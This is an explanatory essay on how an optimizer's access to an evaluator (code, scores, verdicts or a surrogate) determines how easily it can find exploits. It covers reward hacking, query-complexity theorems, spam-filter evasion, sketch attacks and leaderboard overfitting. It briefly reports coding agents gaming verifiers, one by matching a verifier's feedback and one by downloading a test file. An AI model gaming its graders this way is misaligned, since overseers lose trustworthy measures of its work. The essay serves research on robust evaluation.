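# How an optimizer's access to its evaluator affects what it can exploit

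## What an optimizer can know about its evaluator

An evaluator is anything that scores or accepts candidates, such as a spam filter, a program's test suite, a model that grades another model's answers, or the eligibility rule for a grant. An optimizer is anything that searches for candidates that the evaluator scores highly, such as an attack algorithm, a coding agent, a training procedure, or a person filling in the grant form. Evaluators make mistakes, so a hard enough search tends to find candidates that score well only because the evaluator is wrong about them. Security researchers call some of these candidates adversarial examples, and people who train language models call the same problem reward hacking.

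The problem is older than language models. NIST, the US standards agency, traces it to work from 1988 and to 2004 papers on evading spam filters in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). An obvious defense is to keep the evaluator secret. Exam boards lock up their papers, and benchmark makers withhold the test answers. How much this helps depends on what stays secret and what the optimizer can still learn.

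Let E(x) be the score the evaluator gives a candidate x, and Q(x) the candidate's true quality by the standard the evaluator is meant to measure. An exploit is an x with high E(x) and low Q(x). *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, saying that reward hacking occurs where the reward used in training far exceeds the true reward. But a gap between E(x) and Q(x) isn't always exploitable. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if E(x) = Q(x) + c for some constant c, the evaluator still ranks every candidate correctly, so the top scorer is still the best candidate. An error matters here when it lifts a bad candidate above a good one or over the threshold for acceptance.

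Measuring Q directly usually takes too many resources, or nobody knows how to do it, so researchers use a second, better-protected evaluation in its place. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents improve a program against a public score, while the researchers keep a private score to check whether the improvement is real. A private evaluation whose results never reach the optimizer is called a held-out evaluation.

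### Whether exploits exist, and what it costs to find one

Whether exploits exist depends only on E and Q, so hiding a faulty test file does not fix the test. How hard an exploit is to find also depends on the optimizer's budget and what it can see. Secrecy can change only this difficulty.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 about when an imperfect score can be exploited. In these theorems, a policy is a model whose outputs are adjusted by reward during training, and a score is unhackable if switching to a policy with a better expected score never worsens expected quality. When the set of available policies contains an open set (roughly, when small adjustments in every direction are possible), the only unhackable scores are those that rate all policies alike and those that rank them exactly as true quality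 does. When the set of policies is finite, some useful imperfect score is always unhackable, apart from a degenerate case. Training adjusts weights continuously, so the first theorem seems closer to practice. It guarantees that, for any imperfect score that doesn't rate all policies alike, some change of policy improves the expected score while worsening expected quality, but it doesn't establish how much worse quality gets or how long an optimizer would take to find such a change.

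*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) separates whether exploitable errors exist from how hard they are to find. It considers a classifier, such as one for images, and an attacker who may alter each input slightly. Let η be the share of inputs on which an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier and unlimited computing power could force an error. The paper measures the difficulty of finding such errors by query complexity, which is the smallest number of queries to the classifier with which some attacker can, with 99% probability, force errors on at least half as many inputs. An attacker with unlimited queries would end up knowing the classifier exactly, so query access and full knowledge lie on one scale.

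The attacker in this definition knows the task, the correct answers and the learning algorithm. It lacks only the classifier's training sample and any random numbers used in training. If it had both, it could rebuild the classifier without querying it.

Rarity, as well as secrecy, can keep an optimizer from finding an exploit. Wahi notes that under ordinary sampling a language model gives some positive probability to every text it is allowed to produce, so no exploit is strictly impossible, but many are too rare to turn up. Wahi gives a toy model with five possible outputs, one of which is an exploit with a true quality of 0.1, a perfect score and a probability of 0.5%. The optimizer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As n increases, average true quality first rises from about 0.31 to about 0.68. But the optimizer picks the exploit whenever it appears, so with thousands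 of draws average quality falls towards 0.1. The exploit has an even chance of appearing within 139 draws. With a second evaluator, whose worst error is on an output that the model produces half the time, quality falls from the start.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for training. If the score is wrong only about outputs that the starting policy almost never produces, training on the faulty score leads to nearly the same policy as training on the true one. The proof covers a simplified policy answering a single prompt. The guarantee also holds only for a limited training time, because the wrongly scored outputs must be exponentially rarer at the start as training gets longer.

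### The levels of access

The security literature classifies attackers by what they can see. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists four levels of access, from most to least: full knowledge of the model, its numerical scores, only its verdicts, and only a substitute model to practice on. We can add a fifth level, in which the optimizer has none of these.

**Code and gradients.** With white-box access, the optimizer can read the evaluator's code or weights. If the evaluator is a short program, reading it may be enough to find which cases the tests leave out. If it is a neural network, nobody can find the flaw by reading millions of weights, but the optimizer can compute a gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise if each feature of the candidate increased slightly. A modest colour image has about 150,000 pixel values, and one calculation back through the network gives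 the rates for all of them. Without the gradient, the optimizer would have to change each value in turn and get a new score each time. Gradients exist only where the score varies smoothly, so a pass-or-fail test suite has none, and text is difficult because words can't change by small amounts.

For a coding agent, white-box access can be as simple as a file it can open. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), the agent gets an evaluator it can read and run but not edit, and a public test set that includes the correct answers. Its instructions forbid using those answers except through the evaluator, but nothing else prevents it from doing so.

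An optimizer with query access can submit candidates and see the evaluator's output. If the output is a numerical score, the optimizer can tell which of two bad candidates scores slightly higher and use that to raise the score step by step.

Reinforcement learning climbs in this way. The policy produces several answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the evaluator accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a weight of about +2.5 and each of the other seven about −0.35. With θ for the policy's weights and p_θ(x) for the probability that it produces x, the basic rule is

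$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \text{average over sampled } x \text{ of } E(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x).$$

The gradient in this formula (the part after E(x)) is that of the policy, which the trainer owns. The evaluator contributes a single number per answer. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method therefore works even when the score is discontinuous or comes from an unknown process, but ignores the score's slope. The alternative, pathwise estimation, uses the slope and so needs access to the evaluator's internals. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) distinguishes the two methods by whether they need the values f(x) or the derivatives f′(x).

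Access to an evaluator's gradients can make optimization much faster. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to score highly on a model that rates pictures for beauty. Passing the rating model's gradients back into the generator raised the ratings more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning from the ratings alone. The pictures improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. This result covers one evaluator in a domain where gradients work well, and the factor measures how fast the score rose, which only loosely indicates how fast an exploit appeared.

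**Verdicts.** An evaluator that answers only "accept" or "reject" gives the optimizer much less information. Until the first acceptance, each rejection rules out one candidate but doesn't indicate which direction to search in. After that the search gets easier, because the optimizer can change an accepted candidate in small steps, checking each time that it still passes. NIST describes a family of attacks that follow the boundary between the two verdicts this way.

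**A surrogate only.** A surrogate is an evaluator that the optimizer can use freely in place of the real one. The optimizer finds exploits on the surrogate, where it can use gradients, and then submits them to the real evaluator. An exploit transfers if it works on both. How often this happens depends on how many errors the two evaluators share, and different models often share errors. An optimizer with query access to the real evaluator can also build a surrogate. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how to do this for rewards that have no gradient, such as the result of a physics simulation, by training a differentiable model to imitate the reward and then following that model's gradients.

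The optimizer may know the task but **nothing** about its evaluator. This is rare, because an optimizer that has encountered other graders has a rough idea of what graders reward, which serves as a crude surrogate for the evaluator.

Real cases mix the levels. An attacker may know a model's architecture without its weights, which NIST calls gray-box access.

### The inside, the answers and the random draws

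Calling an evaluator "hidden" is ambiguous because any of three things may be hidden. The first is its inside, meaning its code, weights, rubric or test cases. The second is its answers, meaning the scores or verdicts it returns. The third is any random draws it makes, such as which of fifty criteria it applies on a given day. A tax office that publishes its rules and picks returns for audit by lottery hides only the draws. A programming contest with secret test cases and a live leaderboard hides the inside but shows the scores.

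The usual way to train a language model against a secret judge resembles the contest. Developers don't show the policy the judge's prompt or weights, but every reward is the judge's answer to a query, and the training procedure acts on all of these answers. There were 76,800 in each run of a small experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the number at 5.3 million for the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The policy therefore has query access to its judge, however carefully the developers guard the code.

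Answers leak in smaller ways too. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of passes that agents had not earned, includes a case in which an agent inserted an unexplained constant whose output exactly matched a clue in the verifier's partial feedback. In another case, the agent downloaded the exact test file from a public website. A developer who occasionally checks a protected test set, and uses the average result to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, also passes some information about that set to the optimizer. For this reason, Wahi recommends a final set that nobody has touched.

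An evaluator that uses random draws can draw once and keep the result, or draw again for every candidate. If it keeps the result, the draw acts like a hidden part of the evaluator's internals, and the optimizer can uncover it query by query. If it draws again each time, knowing the last draw doesn't help with the next, though an optimizer with many answers can still learn what does well on average.

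### A million candidates

Suppose there are 1,000,000 candidates, numbered 000000 to 999999, and 100 of them are exploits: those whose first four digits are 7314.

The same 100 numbers are exploits in every case, but the optimizer's access affects how many queries it needs to find one. An optimizer that can read the rule can write down 731400 without making a query. If the rule were encoded in a neural network's weights, the optimizer would have to search for it, but could use gradients to help. An optimizer that sees only verdicts and tries numbers at random needs about 10,000 tries on average to find an exploit, and about 30,000 to be 95% sure of finding one. If the evaluator returns a score that rises with each correct leading digit, the optimizer can find the digits one at a time in at most 40 tries.

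If the optimizer has a surrogate with 100 exploits, 30 of which also fool the real evaluator, it can find all 100 without querying the real evaluator, then submit them one by one. The first success takes three or four tries on average. Even if only one of the 100 fooled the real evaluator, finding it would take about 50 tries, roughly 200 times fewer than random search.

An optimizer that can't see the evaluator's answers can't tell which of its tries worked. How much this matters depends on the optimizer's goal. A fraudster who submits a thousand claims and needs one to pay out may not care which one it was, but a training procedure can't make an exploit more frequent without knowing that it worked. A surrogate still helps when the answers are hidden, since a single submission from its list succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a random number.

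In the final case, the evaluator draws four new digits for every submission. Reading the code then reveals only that each candidate has a one in 10,000 chance of working, and a number that worked before is no more likely to work again than any other. This toy example overstates the benefit of randomness because its draws share almost no errors. Redrawing would not help against a candidate that fooled the evaluator under every draw.

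If hiding an evaluator multiplies the number of queries needed to find an exploit by 10,000, that is close to complete protection against an applicant who may apply once a year. But a training run with 76,800 queries could cover the increase more than seven times over. So the evidence has to show whether hiding an evaluator puts its exploits out of reach or only multiplies the queries needed to find them, and by how much.

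## Mathematical results: finding errors with gradients and with queries

When an evaluator returns a numerical score, an optimizer can often learn from queries what it would otherwise learn by reading the code. Mathematicians know fairly precisely how many queries this takes for some simple kinds of evaluator. For a few others, they have proved, or have good reason to believe, that the number is extremely large.

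### Replacing a gradient with scores

Let a candidate x be a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. To find out how the score responds to the i-th number, an optimizer can raise that number by a small amount u, submit the altered candidate and compute

$$\frac{E(x+u\,e_i)-E(x)}{u},$$

where e_i is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else. This quantity, a finite difference, is close to the true slope if u is small and the score varies smoothly. Repeating the step for every number takes d + 1 queries, counting the one for x itself. In general there is no shortcut, because the gradient consists of d unknown numbers and each new query supplies only one equation about them.

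An optimizer that has the code needs much less computation to find a gradient. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, recalls a technique from the early 1980s that turns any program made of differentiable steps into one that computes the whole gradient in at most about four times the original running time. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, one gradient therefore takes about as long as four evaluations with the code, compared with 150,001 evaluations without it.

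The optimizer can also start moving before it knows the whole gradient. It picks a random direction z, asks for two scores, and uses

$$g=\frac{E(x+uz)-E(x)}{u}\,z$$

as its estimate. If the entries of z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then g equals the gradient on average, apart from a small error that shrinks with u. A single g is a poor guide, though. Its squared length is on average about d times that of the gradient, and nearly all of the excess is movement in irrelevant directions. So the optimizer has to take smaller steps, and more of them.

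Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved that methods of this kind usually need at most d times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that no method based on pairs of scores can improve on this factor of d by more than a constant or, in some cases, logarithmic factor. To get within ε of the best score, a gradient method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, and a method that uses pairs of scores needs on the order of d/ε². Using about d queries per step reduces the number of steps to that of the gradient method, but the total number of queries is still on the order of d/ε².

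Random noise in the scores can increase the number of queries the optimizer needs. If the two scores in a pair come from the same random draw, most of the noise cancels when the optimizer subtracts one from the other. If the evaluator makes a new draw for every submission, the hardest functions require d²/ε² queries or more, according to Duchi and colleagues. With d = 1,000, that is another factor of a thousand. But for scores that are a simple weighted sum, the extra factor almost disappears.

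These theorems assume that the score can't change arbitrarily fast and that it is concave, meaning it has no lesser peaks where an optimizer could get stuck. (The papers minimize a convex function, which is the same problem with the sign flipped.) Neural networks are not concave. For functions with many peaks, Nesterov and Spokoiny bound only the time needed to reach a point where the slope is nearly zero, which may be the top of a minor peak. But an optimizer with white-box access can get stuck there too, so losing the guarantee of reaching the highest peak doesn't obviously widen the gap between the two kinds of access.

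### A scoring rule with 1,000 weights

Suppose an automatic essay grader measures 1,000 features of an essay and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$E(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{1000}x_{1000}.$$

If an evaluator gives a large weight to a feature that has little to do with quality, such as the number of semicolons, an optimizer can exploit the evaluator by increasing that feature. Someone who can read the weights can find the feature without making any queries.

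Someone who sees only scores can submit a candidate in which feature 1 equals one and every other feature equals zero. The score is then w_1. A thousand such queries, one for each feature, recover every weight exactly. With fewer than a thousand queries, some combination of the weights stays undetermined.

Now suppose the grader only announces whether the total reaches a pass mark. Each answer carries at most one bit of information. A thousand weights at ten-bit precision come to 10,000 bits, so learning them takes at least about 10,000 queries. Repeated halving comes close to this figure. The optimizer finds a candidate just at the pass mark, then finds each weight by narrowing down how far it can move the corresponding feature before the verdict changes. Each halving adds one bit of precision. (Verdicts reveal the weights only relative to one another, since doubling all of them along with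 the pass mark would change nothing.)

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out this procedure in full with spam filters in mind. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed is therefore one that affects the verdict. The spammer adjusts that feature until the message is almost exactly on the boundary, shifts the feature by one unit, and then changes each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips again. A feature with a small weight needs a large change, so the size of the change gives the weight. The number of queries needed to find a weight to within a factor of 1 + ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

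Halving isn't possible when a feature is either present or absent, as words in an email are. Lowd and Meek prove that in this case even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. But the spammer only wants an accepted message that differs as little as possible from their ideal sales pitch, and doesn't need to know which words matter. Starting from any accepted message, they can repeatedly undo a difference, or replace two differences with one, whenever the filter still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek prove that this process ends after a polynomial number of queries, with at most twice the minimum number of differences.

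They also tried it on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16% of runs on one type of filter and 28% on the other, the spammer never found a first word that flipped the verdict. Among the remaining runs, more than half ended within 17% of the minimum, and the median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use.

So an optimizer can find a nearly optimal exploit even when learning the whole evaluator seems infeasible. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result from weighted sums to any classifier whose accepted or rejected candidates form a convex region (one without dents or holes). Its algorithms also use polynomially many queries and don't reconstruct the boundary.

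Lowd and Meek also give a counterexample, in which a filter accepts exactly two messages out of all the combinations of n words. The spammer has one of them and would much prefer the other. Every other message gets the same rejection, so the spammer can only guess, and with 100 words there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The filter's rule is very short, but the search takes so many guesses because each rejection rules out only the message tried.

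### Errors in unpredictable places

Most real evaluators lie between these two extremes. Głuch and Urbanke consider an attacker that queries the evaluator and then has to commit to a plan for altering inputs. They prove a lower bound on their measure of query complexity. The bound depends on how unpredictable the evaluator's errors are to an attacker who lacks the training examples.

With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can tell apart at most 2^q situations, so it chooses among at most 2^q plans. Let p be the share of possible training samples for which the single best plan would succeed. Then all the plans together succeed for a share of at most 2^q · p. To succeed with 99% probability, the attacker therefore needs

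$$q \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{0.99}{p}.$$

Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary, which roughly measures how many different boundaries training could have produced and how evenly the probability is spread among them. Because the bound is logarithmic, it gives little protection unless p is extremely small. If no plan works against more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, the formula guarantees only that an attacker needs about 20 queries. To guarantee a million queries, p would have to be around 2 to the power of minus one million.

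That can happen if the classifier's errors in many places are independent. In Głuch and Urbanke's example, two classes of points lie on two parallel lines, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Its errors in any one place depend on how the nearby training examples happen to be spaced, so an attacker who maps the errors at one end of the lines learns nothing about those at the other. To achieve a fixed share of the possible damage, the attacker needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A classifier that separates the same two classes with a straight line lacks this protection, because two binary searches locate the line approximately, however many training examples were used.

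Their other example is a small neural network that has to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from those on a sphere of radius 1.3. In experiments they cite, such a network in 500 dimensions had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ on ordinary points, but shifting points by about 0.18 was enough to make it wrong on half of them. For a simplified model of this network, Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the dimension d. They expect about d² queries to be enough, since the boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes roughly d² numbers to describe. In 500 dimensions, that is on the order of 250,000 queries.

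Nobody has shown that the evaluators people actually use are protected in this way. The proofs cover two artificial tasks, and Głuch and Urbanke suspect that neural networks are much less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers. Transfer is also evidence against such protection, because if one set of altered inputs fools many separately trained models, then p is large and the formula guarantees almost nothing.

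Developers who can only query an evaluator may be unable to certify how often small changes to the input cause errors. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, give simple families of classifiers for which no fixed number of queries is enough to do this. They also show that, for certain families, if some attacker can reliably find the errors with few queries, then a developer can learn a robust classifier from a modest number of examples.

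### Learning a hidden random matrix

Some evaluators rely on random numbers that their designers draw once and keep secret. The most thoroughly studied of these evaluators are linear sketches, short random summaries of large data sets.

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products and wants to track the sum of the squares of their sales, which is high when a few products dominate. Instead of keeping 1,000 counts, it assigns each product a random sign, +1 or −1, and keeps one running total, adding the product's sign for each sale and subtracting it for each return. On average, the square of this total equals the sum of squares, because the cross terms between different products cancel. A practical version keeps many such totals, each with its own signs, and averages their squares. The accuracy guarantee holds for any pattern of sales, provided the pattern was chosen independently of the signs.

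Now suppose a customer can see the estimate after every transaction. They buy one unit of the first product, and the estimate becomes 1. They then buy one unit of each other product in turn and return it if the estimate does not rise. They keep about 500 products, all with the same sign as the first. The true sum of squares is then about 500. The running total is also about 500 in size, and the estimate is its square, about 250,000. The customer has made the estimate about 500 times too high with about a thousand purchases and without seeing any of the signs. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes an attack of this sort on the version with many totals.

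The customer can do this without intending to cheat, because anyone who keeps the changes that raise the score and discards the rest will do the same thing. Reinforcement learning does something very similar.

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) proved that no linear sketch, however well designed, can resist adaptive inputs unless it is nearly as large as the data. The evaluator in the proof keeps r weighted totals of n numbers. Each total has its own secret weights, and together the weights form a matrix with r rows. The evaluator can use unlimited computing power to turn those totals into an answer. It only has to say whether the data, viewed as a vector, is short (length at most 1) or long (length at least B), and any answer is acceptable in between.

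The attack begins with random vectors. The totals depend only on the part of a vector that lies in the r-dimensional space spanned by the matrix's rows, which the attacker doesn't know at first. When the evaluator answers "long", that part is on average slightly longer than usual. One answer reveals little, so the attacker collects many vectors that get this answer and computes the direction they have most in common. This direction lies almost entirely within that space. The attacker then looks for another direction at right angles to the first, and continues until it has found nearly all of them. With these directions, it can construct long vectors that barely affect the totals, so the evaluator can't distinguish them from zero.

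The attack runs in polynomial time and uses a number of queries polynomial in r and B, so cryptographic techniques that only defeat polynomial-time attackers cannot protect a linear sketch. Hardt and Woodruff also rule out differential privacy, which adds noise to answers so that they reveal little about a secret, although such noise does help protect a reused test set.

The attack depends on adapting to earlier answers. It uses at most r rounds, and the attacker can choose all the queries in a round before the round begins. Hardt and Woodruff point out that if there were substantially fewer rounds, a sketch could answer each one from a fresh block of its totals, and breaking it could then take more than polynomially many queries.

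Changing how the evaluator computes its answers can increase the number of queries an attack needs without removing the weakness. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) studies a popular sketch for finding the largest entries in a data set. The paper presents an attack that breaks the standard method with about as many queries as the sketch has entries. It also presents a replacement method, using a slightly modified sketch, that withstands a number of queries that grows with the square of the sketch's size. If the constants were equal, a sketch with 10,000 entries would withstand about 100 million queries instead of about 10,000.

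### Giving away fewer answers

Hiding works much better if the published answers rarely change. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) considers data streams in which an adversary can add items but can't remove them, so the sum of squares can only grow. If the sum never exceeds a million and the evaluator publishes it to the nearest factor of two, the published figure changes only about 20 times.

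The defense, called sketch switching, keeps several independent sketches and uses them one at a time. The evaluator repeats its old answer until the current sketch's estimate differs from it by enough, then publishes the new estimate and switches to a fresh sketch. By the time the adversary learns anything about a sketch's random numbers, the evaluator has stopped using it. For many standard statistics, this and a related method need only modestly more memory than an unprotected sketch.

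If the adversary can also remove items, it can push the true value up and down as often as it likes, and every change reveals something about the evaluator. This long looked like a fundamental barrier, but Woodruff and Zhou's monograph, from July 2026, presents an algorithm that accurately estimates the sum of squares under adaptive additions and removals, with memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the data size. The monograph also confirms that linear sketches need memory polynomial in the data size to stay accurate on such streams. The algorithm doesn't contradict Hardt and Woodruff's theorem, which identifies a weakness only in linear sketches, so secret randomness can last in other kinds of evaluators.

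### When the adversary sees the matrix at once

*The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) removes the secrecy altogether. In each round, the adversary chooses the next piece of data, the algorithm draws new random bits and answers, and the adversary then sees the answer, the bits and the algorithm's entire memory. This adversary has the matrix from the start, whereas Hardt and Woodruff's attacker had to learn it.

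Ajtai and colleagues prove that, against an adversary with unlimited computing power, estimating the sum of squares to within a certain constant factor takes memory proportional to the number of possible items, which rules out a short summary. Randomness can still help, because the adversary has to choose its data before it sees the next random draw. On long streams, their algorithm for finding frequent items uses less memory than the best deterministic one.

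Evaluators can do more against an adversary with realistic computing power. Suppose an evaluator publishes a matrix of random whole numbers and uses it to compute totals of the data modulo some large number. There are far more possible data sets than possible totals, so many data sets must share the same totals, and the difference between two of them is a nonzero vector that the matrix turns into zeros. An adversary could exploit such a vector, but finding one with small entries is the Short Integer Solution problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible at suitable sizes. Assuming that it is, Ajtai and colleagues can estimate the number of distinct items in a stream with additions and removals, using much less memory than the data would take. The estimate is crude, and with a million possible items, one setting allows it to be wrong by a factor of about 30. The algorithm has no secret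 key, so its protection comes entirely from the difficulty of the computation, and evaluators that do have secret keys can achieve more.

### Polynomial and exponential cost

For weighted sums, concave scores and linear sketches, an attacker who can only query the evaluator must do more work than one who can see inside it, by a factor of the number of dimensions or some power of the evaluator's size. One of Lyu, Zhao and Qin's small training runs used 76,800 queries, far more than the 10,000 verdicts that are enough to reveal 1,000 weights. But even the 5.3 million queries in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would be enough for only about 35 full finite-difference gradients for an image with 150,000 values.

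A search can take exponential time when failed attempts give no information about where to look next, as with the filter that accepts two messages, or when using the available information would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Neither condition seems to describe a reward model well. Developers train reward models to give graded scores, and similar answers usually get similar scores, which is the kind of information that makes a search faster. This argument relies on resemblance, however, and none of these theorems gives a useful upper or lower limit on the number of queries needed to exploit a large neural network.

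The lower bound of d queries applies to the hardest functions with d inputs. If a learned judge's score depends mainly on a few features, such as length and confidence of tone, an optimizer that varies those features may need very few queries. The number of weights in the judge doesn't indicate how many queries an optimizer needs either, because Lowd and Meek's spammer found nearly optimal messages without learning the filter's weights.

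The attacks also assume that the optimizer can submit any input. Hardt and Woodruff's attacker sends carefully designed random vectors, but a policy in training can submit only texts that it already produces with some probability. This limit could make an exploit much harder to reach than the theorems suggest. However, the policy starts with a lot of information about what graders tend to reward, while the finite-difference methods assume none.

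The optimization theorems concern only the number of queries needed to reach a high score, so they don't show whether true quality would rise for a while before falling, as in Wahi's toy model with a rare exploit, or fall from the start.

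## Mathematical results: how long a secret test set lasts

Machine learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, rely on a partly hidden evaluator. The organizer publishes n questions, keeps the correct answers (the labels) secret, and reports the share of questions each submission gets right. This share is E, and Q is the submission's accuracy on all questions of the same kind. Each reported score reveals something about the labels, so a competitor can overfit to the test set, which means learning to do well on these n questions without getting better at new ones.

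The error from reusing a test set is easiest to measure when no method can truly beat chance. Suppose a test set has 10,000 true-or-false questions whose labels come from coin flips. Every method has a true accuracy of 50%, so any reported accuracy above 50% is error. In real tasks, competitors can predict many of the labels, so *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) suggests counting only the questions that remain hard as the test set size, n.

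### Submissions fixed in advance

Suppose a competitor writes all k submissions before seeing any scores. Each score is then an average over n independent questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that a given score is off by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of k scores is off by that much is at most k times larger. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

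$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

For n = 10,000, that is 2.2 percentage points with 400 submissions, 2.5 with 10,000 and 3.0 with a million. The error is of order √(log k / n), so a modest test set can accurately score very many submissions if the competitor writes them without using the scores.

Hoeffding's inequality requires each submission to be independent of the labels. A submission based on earlier scores isn't independent, because those scores depend on the labels.

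### The boosting attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that takes advantage of this. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) tested a version in which the attacker first submits k lists of random answers. Each list gets about 5,000 of the 10,000 questions right, give or take 50. If a list scores below half, the attacker flips all of its answers, so that 4,960 correct answers become 5,040. Every list is now at least slightly better than chance. The attacker then submits a list made up of the majority answer to each question among the k lists.

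If each label and each answer is written as +1 or −1, a list's score can be expressed as a, the average of answer times label over all n questions. For a random list, a is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Flipping the bad lists replaces a with its absolute value, which averages √(2/(πn)). For n = 10,000 that is about 0.008, which corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + 0.008)/2, or 50.4%.

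Now take a single question and count each list's vote as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The sum of the k votes has a mean of k√(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right when the sum is positive, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}}{\sqrt{k}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 400 submissions this is Φ(0.16), so the reported accuracy is about 56%. With 10,000 submissions it is Φ(0.80), or about 79%. The true accuracy is still 50%. By comparison, the best of 10,000 random lists would score only about 52%.

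When k is much smaller than n, the gain over 50% is approximately √(k/n)/π, so adaptive submissions can cause an error of order √(k/n). In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels, the attack raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The formula without the small-k approximation gives 79%. Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them, which has the same effect as halving k. With 10,000 labels, 10,000 submissions then reach about 71%.

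Feldman and colleagues point out that only the last submission depends on any scores. The attacker can send all the random lists at once, so limiting the number of rounds does not help against this attack, though it might help against Hardt and Woodruff's attack on sketches.

If the organizer reports exact scores, 10,000 submissions are enough to do much better than 79%. The attacker can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises, which reveals one label per submission. More efficient methods recover all n labels in on the order of n/log n submissions. But the boosting attack gains more at first (six points from 400 submissions, compared with two from changing one answer at a time), and it tolerates imprecise scores. Blum and Hardt prove that it works if each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels. Kaggle rounded its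 scores to five decimal places, which was far too precise to prevent the attack.

The attacker doesn't need to know which questions count toward the score, either. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The attack raised the score on those 4,000, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. Competitors may accidentally do a mild version of this when they combine the models that scored best on a leaderboard.

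The attack is much slower when each question has many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They also attacked ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories. Their best attack chose between an existing model's two most likely categories for each image and gained about three points from 5,000 submissions. With true-or-false labels and no prior knowledge, the formula gives a gain of ten points for the same number of test items and submissions. Ordinary use may inflate scores even less, since *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over 100 Kaggle competitions.

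### Noise and the reusable holdout

An organizer can add random noise to each score, which makes the attacker flip some lists that should have stayed as they were. Let r be the size of the noise relative to the natural scatter of the scores, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 labels. The average agreement above 50% after flipping then shrinks by a factor of √(1 + r²), and the attacker needs 1 + r² times as many submissions to get the same result. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) found in simulations that noise with r = 3 mostly neutralizes the attack. By the formula above, 10,000 submissions then reach 60% instead of 79%, but 100,000 would reach 79% again.

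More noise protects the labels for longer but makes every score less useful. Ignoring constants, the noise causes an error of r/√n and the attack causes an error of √(k/n)/r. These are equal when r is k^(1/4), which makes the error about k^(1/4)/√n. This calculation covers only one attack, but Feldman and colleagues report that methods based on differential privacy guarantee roughly the same error against any sequence of submissions. The worst-case error reaches its maximum at around n submissions without noise and around n² with it, which is 100 million for our test set.

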